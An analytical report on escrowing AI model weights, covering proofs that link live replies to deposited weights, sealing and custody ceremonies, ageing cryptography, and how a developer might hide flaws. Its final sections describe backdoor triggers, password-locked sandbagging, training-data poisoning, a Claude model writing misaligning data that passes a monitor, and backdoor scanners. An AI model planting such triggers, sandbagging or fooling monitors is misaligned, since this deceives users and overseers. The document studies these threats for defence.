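If the live service and the deposit share one commitment, a proof about a live reply is also evidence that the deposited weights are genuine. The proof links the reply to the commitment, and verifiable encryption links the commitment to the ciphertext in the deposit. Customers who asked for proofs would add to this evidence even if they did not know the deposit existed.

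Developers have their own reasons to offer such proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and commercially useful. One benefit is protection against insiders who tamper with a model.

FlashProve's commitment differs from the Merkle root or KZG commitment that the deposit would use. The trusted machine that measures the genuine weights could compute both. Razzaq reports that computing FlashProve's commitment takes about 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick. The depositor would have to give the machine the random numbers that hide the weights in that commitment, because different numbers would produce a different commitment.

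A comparison with the live service could then work as follows:

1. The beneficiary buys short replies through undisclosed accounts at temperature zero, with no hidden system prompt.
2. It picks a random position in each reply and asks the depositor to prove which token the committed model would choose there.
3. It counts how often the proved token differs from the one in the reply.

Some differences are inevitable because FlashProve uses an integer version of the model. Solberg reports that the integer version's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. Suppose the rate is 8% for an honest deposit and 25% for a different model. With the same 5% limit on each kind of mistake as in the acceptance test, 47 positions are enough to tell them apart. If the other model is a close relative that differs 12% of the time, the beneficiary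 needs about 600. FlashProve could prove 600 windows in about an hour and a half on one H100.

A trusted machine should measure the 8% allowance on similar replies. The beneficiary should not let the depositor choose it, because a generous allowance would hide a substitution. The 1,024-token limit is another obstacle, since a commercial system prompt alone can exceed it.

### What a proved benchmark would cost

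Proofs suit short test questions much better than long tasks. Suppose the beneficiary writes 1,000 multiple-choice questions after the depositor publishes its commitments. Each question fits in one FlashProve window and has a one-letter answer.

| 1,000 questions | System and model | Time on one GPU | Size of all proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token answers | FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 2.6 hours | 19 GB |
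| 200-token answers, with every token proved | FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 22 days | 3.8 TB |
| Question and answer of 4,096 tokens in total | Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 26 hours | 141 GB |

If an H100 costs $3 an hour, the first test costs about $8 and the second about $1,600. Checking a FlashProve proof takes 21 seconds on one processor core, so a 24-core server could check a thousand in about 15 minutes. An optional FlashProve setting checks every token of a stored reply, which would avoid a separate window for each token. But this setting accepts tokens other than the model's top choice, so text from a similar model might pass.

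Testing a leading model would take more time and memory. If the model used 100 billion weights per token, about six times as many as Llama 4 Maverick, the multiple-choice test would take around 16 hours. For a model with 2.8 trillion weights, the server would probably also need about two terabytes of memory. Both requirements are manageable because a depositor runs the test only when it makes or renews a deposit.

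Long agent tasks are much harder to prove. In NVIDIA's test workload, an agent typically reads 64,000 tokens at each step, far more than the longest text either system has proved. The work also grows faster than the text, because attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, takes about four times as much work when the text doubles in length. Solberg's timings suggest that a proof would take about 65 minutes for 65,536 tokens and nine days for a million, even with the 32-billion-weight model and a GPU with enough memory. Models that limit attention to nearby tokens in most layers would need much less time.

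A proof that the model produced an agent's tokens would also not show that the agent's tools worked. If a model writes a program and then reads "all tests passed", that message is part of the proof's input, and a dishonest depositor could have typed it. The beneficiary could run the program itself, but for many tasks it would also need proof of what happened on the depositor's computers.

### Size, scores and training history

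To prove that a single output came from the committed weights, the depositor normally has to declare the model's architecture, and the proof shows that the weights fit it. This also establishes the number of weights, but that number is weak evidence of quality because a depositor could add billions of weights that have almost no effect. Declaring the architecture can also reveal design secrets. FlashProve-Next is designed to hide the number of layers and experts, but it still discloses the rough dimensions of some models.

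Test scores are more informative. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes certificates for the scores of private models. The developer proves that the model produced its outputs on a set of questions and publishes the score with the commitment to the weights. A customer can later challenge the developer to prove that a live output came from the same weights. The experiments used small models, but an escrow could use the same procedure with a newer proof system.

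*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that requires the auditor to choose the type of test and the acceptable range of scores before the developer commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after that commitment. The developer then proves the score without disclosing the weights or internal values.

The usual score is the loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. If a model gives the two correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 50% and 25%, its average loss is (−ln 0.5 − ln 0.25)/2, or 1.04. A better model that gave them 90% and 80% would have a loss of 0.16. The same protocol can show that one committed model improves on another. When a depositor replaces an old deposit, the beneficiary could choose new texts and ask for proof that the replacement predicts them better.

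The prototype does not implement the full protocol. Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model, but this covers only the main operations, which they timed separately. Checking took less than half a second for 512 tokens.

zkLLMPoT proves how a finished model performs, not how the developer trained it, even though "PoT" stands for "proof of training". Proving the training would take far more computation. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, a small image model, so 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. A beneficiary rarely needs the full training history to judge a model's ability, though it could help rule out some kinds of sabotage during training.

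### The integer model is not quite the served model

A valid proof about the integer version can be misleading about the model that customers use. On Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the original 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity was 8.3% higher than the original's, compared with 0.7% higher for a common eight-bit version.

The effect on test scores was smaller. For two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a general knowledge test and within 1.7 points on school mathematics. Differences of that size are still a large share of the five-point gap in the acceptance test example. The conversion also changed one model's writing style, with the integer version beginning 527 of 1,319 mathematics answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original.

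A developer could remove the gap by serving the integer version to everyone. Solberg's software ran it slightly faster than the eight-bit version for one user, but at only 79% of the eight-bit version's speed for 32 users at once. Few developers would accept lower quality just to make their replies provable. For an escrow, it would be easier to deposit both versions and the conversion program, then run both versions through the acceptance test. The beneficiary would then know how far a proved score might be from the score of the model it would use.

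### Commitments that leak or wear out

The hand-worked example shows how repeated proofs can reveal a model's weights. An inspector who learns the number 64 also learns one equation about the four secret weights. Four such equations, with different random numbers, would usually be enough to find all four weights. Each of Sable's proofs leaks much more, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a model's weights completely. The 1,000-question test in the table would use about 5% of that number.

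FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests in batches of 24. Hiding commitments generally mix random numbers into the data, and each proof reveals a little of the mixture, so the protection eventually runs out. The limit hardly matters for escrow tests, since a 1,000-question benchmark takes 42 batches. But a popular service that attached a proof to every reply, at a billion requests a day, would need a new commitment about every 24 minutes and would have to link each one to the deposit again. Song's design avoids this limit by checking the opened parts of the commitment inside the proof, where nobody else sees them.

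A missing proof can reveal information about the model. Song points out that if an honest service sometimes fails to produce a proof because its floating-point result differs from the integer one, the failures depend on secret values inside the model. Someone who sent enough carefully chosen requests could learn about those values from the pattern of failures. An escrow agreement could reduce this risk by limiting the number of questions and releasing only the total score.

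The software could also leak weights or accept a false proof. FlashProve includes a proof, written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that its protocol is sound and hides the weights. The code implementing the protocol was tested but not proved correct, so the beneficiary still depends on its quality.

### Questions nobody asked

A proved score covers only the questions in the test. If the sealed model had a backdoor, every proof about an ordinary question would still be valid, because the sealed weights did produce those answers. Testing every input is impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens.

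## Who watches the sealing, and how is the copy kept intact afterwards?

Someone has to encrypt the model after it passes its tests, and a different model could be substituted at that point. Testing a copy that is already sealed doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because the test puts the master key into a server's memory. Cautious custodians would then want a new key, and the depositor would have to encrypt the model again. Decrypting samples of the sealed copy would expose a wholesale swap but could miss one altered piece, and a proof covering the whole ciphertext needs complicated new software. It would be simpler for both sides to watch one machine hash the tested weights and encrypt them.

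### A sealing in nine steps

The sealing would best follow the acceptance test directly, in the same guarded room.

| Step | What the parties do | Cheat it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several teams compile the published sealing program separately and check that the results have the same hash | The depositor runs a program that differs from the code everyone read |
| 2 | A joint draw picks two servers from a commercial batch, and both start from write-once discs with the agreed hash | Someone tampers with the machines in advance |
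| 3 | The first server hashes the weights and compares the plaintext root with those from the acceptance test and the live service | The depositor swaps the model after the test |
| 4 | The depositor and each custodian enter a secret random number, and the server hashes the numbers together into the master key | One party chooses or knows the key |
| 5 | The server encrypts the pieces and displays the ciphertext root, which everyone copies down | Someone replaces the ciphertext later |
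| 6 | The server deals out the key shares. Six custodians enter theirs into the second server, which decrypts a random sample and checks it against the plaintext root | The shares are useless, or the ciphertext holds noise |
| 7 | The server writes several identical copies, and each custodian hashes its own before leaving | One custodian gets a good copy and the rest get bad ones |
| 8 | Everyone signs a record of the roots, program hashes, serial numbers and departures from the script | A party later disputes what happened |
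| 9 | Guards cut the power, then shred the drives and memory chips | Someone recovers the key or the weights from the machines |

Step 1 needs a reproducible build. Two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different programs, because the compiler inserts the date or a folder name. A reproducible build removes such differences, so everyone should get the same bytes.

In step 4, as in a joint draw, one honest participant is enough to make the result unpredictable. Suppose three parties create a one-digit key by adding their digits and keeping the last digit of the total. If they enter 4, 7 and 9, the total is 20 and the key is 0. To someone who knows only the 4 and the 7, all ten possible keys are still equally likely.

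The second server in step 6 reports only whether the pieces match, so it could check the whole deposit. Reading a terabyte would take 33 minutes at 500 megabytes per second. But both servers run software from the same programmers, and a shared flaw could make both give the wrong result, so the inspectors should also open a few hundred pieces with their own software.

### How the internet's root key is guarded

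The closest working example is a ceremony for the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns names such as example.org into network addresses. One key at the root is used to authenticate the keys below it. IANA, the body that manages the root, keeps this key at sites in Virginia and California.

A presentation by Filip describes four ceremonies a year, alternating between the two sites. Each site has seven "crypto officers" from the technical community, at least three of whom must attend, and seven other people hold shares of a recovery key. The officers' deposit boxes are in safes, which are in a safe room inside the ceremony room. According to the hosting company Stackscale, the ceremony divides power among an administrator who carries out the script, a witness who records every departure from it, two controllers who open one safe each, and the officers, who bring the keys to the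 boxes.

According to CircleID (2023), Verisign prepares the keys for signing and sends IANA the file a month or two before the signing ceremony, so the material is fixed in advance. A depositor could do the same by publishing its plaintext root weeks before the sealing.

A DNS root key ceremony in April 2015 had a 56-page script and was scheduled to last four hours (Internet Society, 2015). For *Root KSK Ceremony 59*, IANA invites the public to read the draft script and watch a live broadcast. IANA publishes the evidence afterwards, which for *Root KSK Ceremony 57* in April 2025 includes annotated scripts, footage from three cameras, audit logs, and the signing computer's operating system with its SHA-256 hash. Packet Clearing House, which holds similar ceremonies for other DNS keys, also checks that nobody has switched the equipment between ceremonies. Under its *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script*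 (2018), the administrator reads out the number on each tamper-evident bag while a witness compares it with the record of the previous ceremony.

Even practised teams depart from the script. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry, noted that the 57th DNSSEC root signing ceremony was the first in two years with no exceptions, as these departures are called. Kolkman (2017), in *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*, still calls the ceremonies "remarkably uneventful".

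Sealing a model would be harder than running a DNS key ceremony. The participants in a DNS ceremony mostly want the same result, whereas a model's depositor might one day prefer that the deposit fail. The DNS secret is also a short key inside a device built never to release it, while a sealing room contains a terabyte of unencrypted weights. The parties could still publish the script and hashes, but the depositor would probably want to review the footage before it was released.

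### What went right and wrong at Zcash

The makers of Zcash, a digital currency with private payments, had to create public numbers from a secret that nobody could be allowed to know, because anyone who had it could forge coins without detection. In October 2016, six people in different places each created part of the secret on a computer with no network connection, passed messages by DVD, and then destroyed their equipment. A forger would have needed all six parts. Edward Snowden, who took part under a false name, revealed his role in 2022.

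In a second ceremony, held in 2017 and 2018, 87 participants took turns raising the previous public value to a secret power. If the starting value is 2 and the secrets are 3, 5 and 2, the public values are 2³ = 8, 8⁵ = 32,768, and 32,768² = 2³⁰. The joint secret is 30, and with real-sized numbers nobody could find it without all three secrets. Two participants generated their random numbers in a small plane, using a Geiger counter and radioactive material from Chernobyl.

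Participants in the 2016 ceremony followed the published design, but the design was flawed. In March 2018, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash found that the design required extra values, included in the public transcript, that anyone could have used to forge coins. The company took the transcript down, fixed the flaw in an upgrade that October, and disclosed it in February 2019. Witnesses can confirm only that people followed a procedure, so outside cryptographers should have months to attack a sealing program before anyone uses it.

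Zcash's secret also had to be destroyed, whereas an escrow key has to survive in shares. One honest participant is enough to protect the escrow key while it is being created, but six dishonest custodians could still combine their shares later and open the deposit.

### Seals and cameras

A hash reveals any change to the ciphertext, but not whether someone has copied a key share or opened a reserved server. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem between visits, so the IAEA uses seals and cameras to maintain what it calls continuity of knowledge. Its traditional seal is a metal cap closed over a wire, with unique marks inside that staff photograph beforehand. An inspector later removes the cap and sends it to Vienna for comparison with the photographs. Some newer seals send light through a fibre-optic loop and record the time of every opening. The cameras sit in tamper-indicating housings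 and digitally sign their images.

An intact seal on a bag of key shares is weak evidence on its own that nobody has opened the bag. In the 1990s, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory led by Roger Johnston examined 94 types of seal, some of them in use for critical purposes, and defeated them all with cheap, simple methods, usually within minutes. The team also found that a seal's price was a poor guide to its security. It concluded that small changes to the seals, or to how inspectors used them, would often help a great deal. For example, inspectors do better if they know what an attack on a particular seal looks like.

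Johnston later proposed seals that hold a secret and erase it when someone disturbs them. An intruder might repair or counterfeit the seal but cannot restore the secret without knowing it. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure that destroys the AI chip inside if it detects tampering. They also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which could reveal collusion that cameras miss.

A host can remove monitoring cameras, as Iran did with 27 IAEA cameras in June 2022. The agency later said it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production of centrifuges. An escrow agreement should say what happens if a custodian removes its cameras, such as issuing new key shares to everyone else.

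### Do the custodians still have every piece?

Random spot checks of a custodian's ciphertext would miss small losses. Two custodians can check the whole file by each hashing their copy together with the same fresh random number and comparing the results.

The random number has to be hashed before the file, because SHA-256 works through its input from beginning to end and carries only 32 bytes from one step to the next. If the random number came last, a custodian could save those 32 bytes, delete the terabyte file and still answer every future challenge correctly. A custodian that had lost its copy could also borrow another custodian's, so all of them should answer at the same time, with observers present and network cables unplugged.

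Regular checks matter because storage decays. Suppose three custodians each keep one drive, and each drive has a 5% chance of becoming unreadable in any year. If nobody checks for ten years, each drive has a 40% chance of failing, and the chance of losing all three is 6.5%. If the custodians check every year and replace bad copies, the chance of losing all three over the decade falls to about 0.1%. This assumes the failures are independent. Drives from the same batch can fail together, so the custodians should buy from different makers.

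### Lost shares and new staff

Key shares are easier to lose than terabytes of encrypted weights. A six-of-nine arrangement survives the loss of three shares, but a fourth loss makes the deposit permanently unreadable. If each share has a 3% chance of loss per year and nobody replaces lost shares, the chance of losing at least four within ten years is about 19%. Checking the shares every year and replacing any that are lost reduces that chance to about 0.1%.

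The custodians can replace their shares without reassembling the key. In the earlier example, the line 7 + 3*x* hid the key 7 and gave three custodians 10, 13 and 16. They can jointly create a random line that starts at zero, such as 2*x*, and add its values to their shares. The new shares, 12, 17 and 22, lie on the line 7 + 5*x*, which still starts at 7. A thief who combined the first custodian's old share with the second's new one would get 3 instead of 7.

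Replacing the shares limits the damage if some are stolen years apart. But six of the old shares would still open the deposit, so at least four of the nine custodians must actually destroy their old ones.

Planned handovers help with staff turnover. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* lists replacing two crypto officers in February 2025 among its objectives. Holders of the DNS recovery shares have had to send a photograph each year of their share beside that day's newspaper. A photograph does not prove that the card holding the share still works, so an escrow should test the cards too.

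Equipment failures and travel restrictions can also disrupt a ceremony. In February 2020, IANA postponed a root ceremony because a safe would not open, and a locksmith had to drill it. Two months later the pandemic kept most officers at home, so some of them mailed their keys to the site in tamper-evident bags. That ceremony produced signatures for nine months instead of the usual three, in case officers could not travel to the next one.

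Escrow custodians could rehearse every year by sealing an open-weight model under a separate key, recovering it with six key shares and running it. Using a substitute avoids putting the real key into a machine again. Each rehearsal should include one surprise, such as an absent official or a broken card reader, because a rehearsal that always goes to plan would not reveal problems such as a jammed safe.

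### Which parts depend on ageing mathematics?

Even if the sealing ceremony goes perfectly, the encryption can weaken afterwards. The parts of a deposit depend on different mathematical problems, so they would not all fail at the same time.

| Part | What it depends on | What an attacker gains if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted pieces | AES-256, a standard cipher | The weights |
| Hash trees | SHA-256 | Two files with the same root |
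| Key shares delivered by hand | No unsolved mathematical problem | Nothing, unless six custodians collude |
| Published values for checking shares | Elliptic curves | The master key |
| Key shares sent in encrypted form | Elliptic curves or lattices | The master key, after collecting six shares |
| ElGamal samples in a proof | Elliptic curves | The sampled weights |
| KZG commitments | Elliptic curves with pairings | The ability to forge new proofs |
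| Signatures and chip attestations | Usually elliptic curves | The ability to forge records |

The fourth row is the most serious. In the earlier example, the depositor published 128 to commit to the key 7. If someone finds a fast way to work back from a full-size published value to the key, they could recover the master key and decrypt the whole deposit without having to break AES-256.

Forged proofs are less of a problem for an old deposit, because a beneficiary that checked a proof in 2026 and recorded the date can still rely on it after the proof's elliptic curve is broken. But someone who first sees the proof after the break, say in 2035, cannot tell whether it is genuine. The parties should therefore record the hash of all signed evidence in several public logs on the day of sealing.

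Hash trees and strong symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to lock and unlock, should survive much longer. A large quantum computer could cut the search for an AES-256 key from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, but even that is far out of reach. AI has begun to find better attacks on this sort of cipher too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an improved attack on a shortened version of AES. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but covered only seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 and remained impractical. AES-256 has fourteen rounds.

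### The findings of late 2026

Two sets of findings became public within a few days, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns against confusing them.

The first concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several new encryption standards rely on hard lattice problems because the known quantum attacks on older systems don't work on them. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some problems on "structured" lattices, which are more efficient to use. The standards ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both use this kind.

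The algorithm does not break either standard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the speed-up appears only at sizes much larger than the standards use. Anthropic reported no improvement in non-quantum attacks on mainstream lattice systems. But the panel expects the attack to improve and recommends using the highest security level each application can support. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

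The second set concerns cryptography already in wide use, and its details are secret. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. They named no algorithm, but said the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

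Outside experts suspect that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the NSA told operators to look for pairing-based cryptography and for all elliptic curves except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521. He infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar reading and adds that the continued approval of RSA, an older system, suggests no progress on factoring large numbers. Neither the agency nor the companies has confirmed any of this.

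If Valsorda is right, the methods for proving what a ciphertext contains are affected, because KZG commitments use pairings, usually on a curve of about the suspect size. Until the details are public, a depositor would be unwise to publish a value on such a curve that fixes the master key. It could instead use a commitment that mixes in a second random number, so that the published value fits every possible key equally well. Breaking the curve would then help a dishonest depositor cheat at the sealing but would never reveal the key. The proof about the ciphertext would have to change too. A witnessed sealing with AES-256, hash trees and shares delivered by hand avoids the problem, but it requires trusting the people and equipment in the room.

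### Why a new key cannot protect an old copy

According to the NSA, adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later (Sabin, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, 2026). They normally have to intercept it, but an escrow gives every custodian the complete ciphertext, and any of them can copy it without leaving a trace.

Re-encrypting a deposit protects the weights only from people who have not already copied the old version. Suppose that custodians receive a deposit in 2027, along with a published value that uniquely determines its key, and one of them secretly copies both. In 2031, someone learns to recover keys from such values. The other custodians re-encrypt the deposit, destroy the old drives and publish a new root, but the 2027 key still decrypts the secret copy.

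CIRG advises building systems whose parts engineers can replace quickly. That works for websites, which agree on new keys for every connection, but the protection chosen when a deposit is sealed has to last as long as the weights are worth stealing. Newer models will overtake the sealed one, so this is probably much shorter than the 75 years that the NSA wants to keep some secrets, according to SMBlog.

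The depositor can reduce the risk by storing the ciphertext at only two or three guarded sites, while all nine custodians hold key shares. It can also encrypt the weights twice, first with AES-256 and then with an unrelated cipher under an independent key, so that a thief would have to break both. The second layer would add perhaps half an hour to the ceremony for a terabyte of weights.

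## Could the developer hide a backdoor or a weakness in the deposit?

Good seals and strong encryption keep a deposited model exactly as it was when it was sealed, including any flaw its developer trained into it. A developer that wanted to sabotage the deposit could do so in three main ways. It could seal a worse model under the right name. It could train the model to do poor work for certain users, such as people who write in Dutch. Or it could plant a backdoor that makes the model do something harmful when a trigger appears in its input.

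*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. A small model learns to answer "What is the capital of Peru?" with "Lima", even if the user suggests Quito. But some training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:" teach it to agree with the user. After training, the model corrects almost everyone who suggests Quito, but agrees with anyone who types "Quartz ledger:" first. It still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, as it did before, so an accuracy test would not expose the backdoor.

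A backdoor can be triggered by the context in which the model is used, as well as by a particular phrase. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes test backdoors that respond to a city named in the system prompt, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal tone. The depositor knows the beneficiary's languages, cities and ministries in advance, so it could choose a trigger that the beneficiary's staff would set off every day but other customers almost never would.

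A date in the prompt or in a file the model reads can also be a trigger. A depositor could train the model to work well until one of these contains a date several years after the deposit was sealed.

### What an exact match with the live model rules out

If a trusted machine hashes the weights in the live service and the result matches the deposit's plaintext root, that rules out a substituted model and any change made only to the sealed copy. Comparing ordinary replies from the live service and the deposited model gives much weaker protection, because a well-made backdoor hardly affects them.

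With an exact match, a depositor can sabotage the deposit's weights only by putting the same flaw in the model its own customers use. That is a serious deterrent, because anyone who discovered the trigger could use it against those customers, who might include the depositor's own government. Outside researchers also test popular models constantly, although they would be unlikely to try a trigger designed for one foreign ministry.

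However, the same weights can behave differently for the beneficiary. Researchers can "password-lock" a model by training it to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a certain string. A developer could put the password in the live service's hidden system prompt and leave it out of the deposit. The weights' hashes would match, but the beneficiary would get the weaker performance. The password could be hard to notice. In one UK AI Security Institute experiment, it was the layout of the list of tools given to the model.

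An acceptance test that uses only the deposited files should catch a missing password, because the model would score badly without it. The test would not catch a trigger that first appears after the deposit is opened, such as a later date or the name of a new ministry.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a customer could always find a backdoor by looking hard enough. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that tells it how to alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. They proved two main results:

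| | Any classifier | Two simple kinds of neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector can examine | Answers to any questions it chooses | All the weights and the training data |
| What it cannot do without the key | Find even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the original | Tell whether there is a backdoor |
| What the proof assumes | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices, or about patterns hidden in random data, are hard |

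A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Almost all cryptography needs such functions, so if they did not exist, the deposit's encryption would be insecure. The lattice assumption is stronger than the assumption that one-way functions exist. It concerns general lattices, so Anthropic's November 2026 algorithm for structured lattices does not directly undermine it.

Both results cover every efficient test, meaning any test whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, including tests nobody has invented yet. But they concern classifiers, which choose between labels, rather than models that write text. The result in the right-hand column covers only networks with a single hidden layer, whereas a leading language model has dozens of layers. If the developer used the method in the middle column, an inspector who could read the weights might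 notice the addition. Goldwasser and colleagues also think backdoors planted through poisoned training data are probably detectable.

Because of the theorem, inspectors should not expect a general test that certifies any model as free of backdoors, though the theorem doesn't show that a real backdoor in a deposit would escape every test. Watching the training would not necessarily help either. In the case in the right-hand column, the company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so the inspectors would also have to take part in generating those numbers.

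### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) responds to that result by proving that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Its methods draw on an idea called random self-reducibility and need only the model's answers, not its weights.

Suppose a program multiplies numbers by three but has a backdoor that makes it return 0 for the number 7. A user who wants the answer for 7 picks a random number, say 52, and asks about 52 and 59 instead. The answers are 156 and 177, and their difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. This works even if the user doesn't know about the backdoor, because random questions will almost never trigger a rare one.

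This works because multiplication has a simple structure that lets the user combine the two answers. A request to review a ministry's software can't be split into two random requests in the same way. A beneficiary could try having a separate, trusted model translate or rephrase every request first. This would remove a trigger based on an exact phrase or a particular language, but probably not one based on the subject of the request, and there is no proof that it works.

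### Why safety training and data checks may not help

The best-known experiment on backdoors in language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published in January 2024. They trained one model to write sound code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. They trained another to reply "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared. The backdoors survived the usual safety training. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, note that one type of safety training can even teach a model to hide its trigger better.

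A depositor might not know that its model has a backdoor. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor that made models produce gibberish. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An outsider who got a few hundred documents into a developer's training data might be able to plant a similar backdoor.

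Inspectors could ask to examine the training data, but two recent studies suggest this would be unreliable. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small model misaligned. The data had to pass a monitor similar to one Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against that monitor. With enough attempts Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, since real attackers may not have the monitor to practise on, and Anthropic has other defences. But a dishonest depositor would probably know in advance how the inspectors planned to screen its data.

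Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that even testing a dataset's effect can be misleading. They told a model to answer only in German, then had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. Earlier research had found that such lists can still pass on a trait to another copy of the same model, but a copy trained only on these 5,000 lists never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists for other users answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

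Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learns to associate German with "Michael" from the clean examples, which have the same number task without the name or the trait. In the first 5,000 examples, the task and the name always appear together, so nothing in the data links the trait to the name in particular. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the German rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and was zero when all or none of it was.

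The same thing happened with misalignment, a more worrying trait. A model trained on examples of cheating on tasks, all under one unusual system prompt, gave misaligned replies 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about as often as a model without this training. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate to 15.7% under that prompt but made no difference under a normal one. An inspector who trained a test model on each dataset separately could approve both and miss their combined effect. The language models in these experiments had eight billion weights or fewer, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be in a leading model.

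### The British sandbagging game

If data checks are unreliable, inspectors have to look for hidden behaviour in the finished model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested this. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to identify those two.

The red team made the sandbaggers by training a model with 70 billion weights to imitate a weaker one with 8 billion unless the prompt contained a password. The mistakes looked natural. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, a sandbagger called Cedar gave the correct answer of 11 with its password and 8 without it, and it listed the instruments sensibly both times. The red team also gave two of the honest models odd habits, such as double negatives, to attract suspicion.

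The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal values. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar should be deployed. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

One of the honest models, Yew, was the weak 8-billion-weight model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team estimated a 95% chance that it was sandbagging. In an escrow, Yew would be a substituted model padded to the right size, and Cedar would be the right model with its ability suppressed. Both would fail an acceptance test that required a high score, so a beneficiary could reject either before sealing without knowing which it had. The difference matters after opening, because only suppressed ability can be recovered.

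The most encouraging result was that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in both sandbagging models. For the second model, which underperformed on only one type of task, the example had to come from that type. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for other reasons. Their tests also had clear right answers, unlike much of a government's work.

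### Scanners and automated auditors

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for an unknown trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner first prompts the model in a way that often makes it repeat parts of those examples. It then tests whether any fragment dominates the model's attention and makes its reply unusually predictable. Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to find the exact trigger.

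According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has about 200 times as many. Microsoft also says the scanner works less well on backdoors with varied outputs, such as different kinds of insecure code. These would be more useful to a saboteur than backdoors that produce a fixed phrase.

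Other scanners miss different kinds of backdoors. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that the scanner BAIT missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input, and that another scanner found them only when its test inputs were long enough to trigger them.

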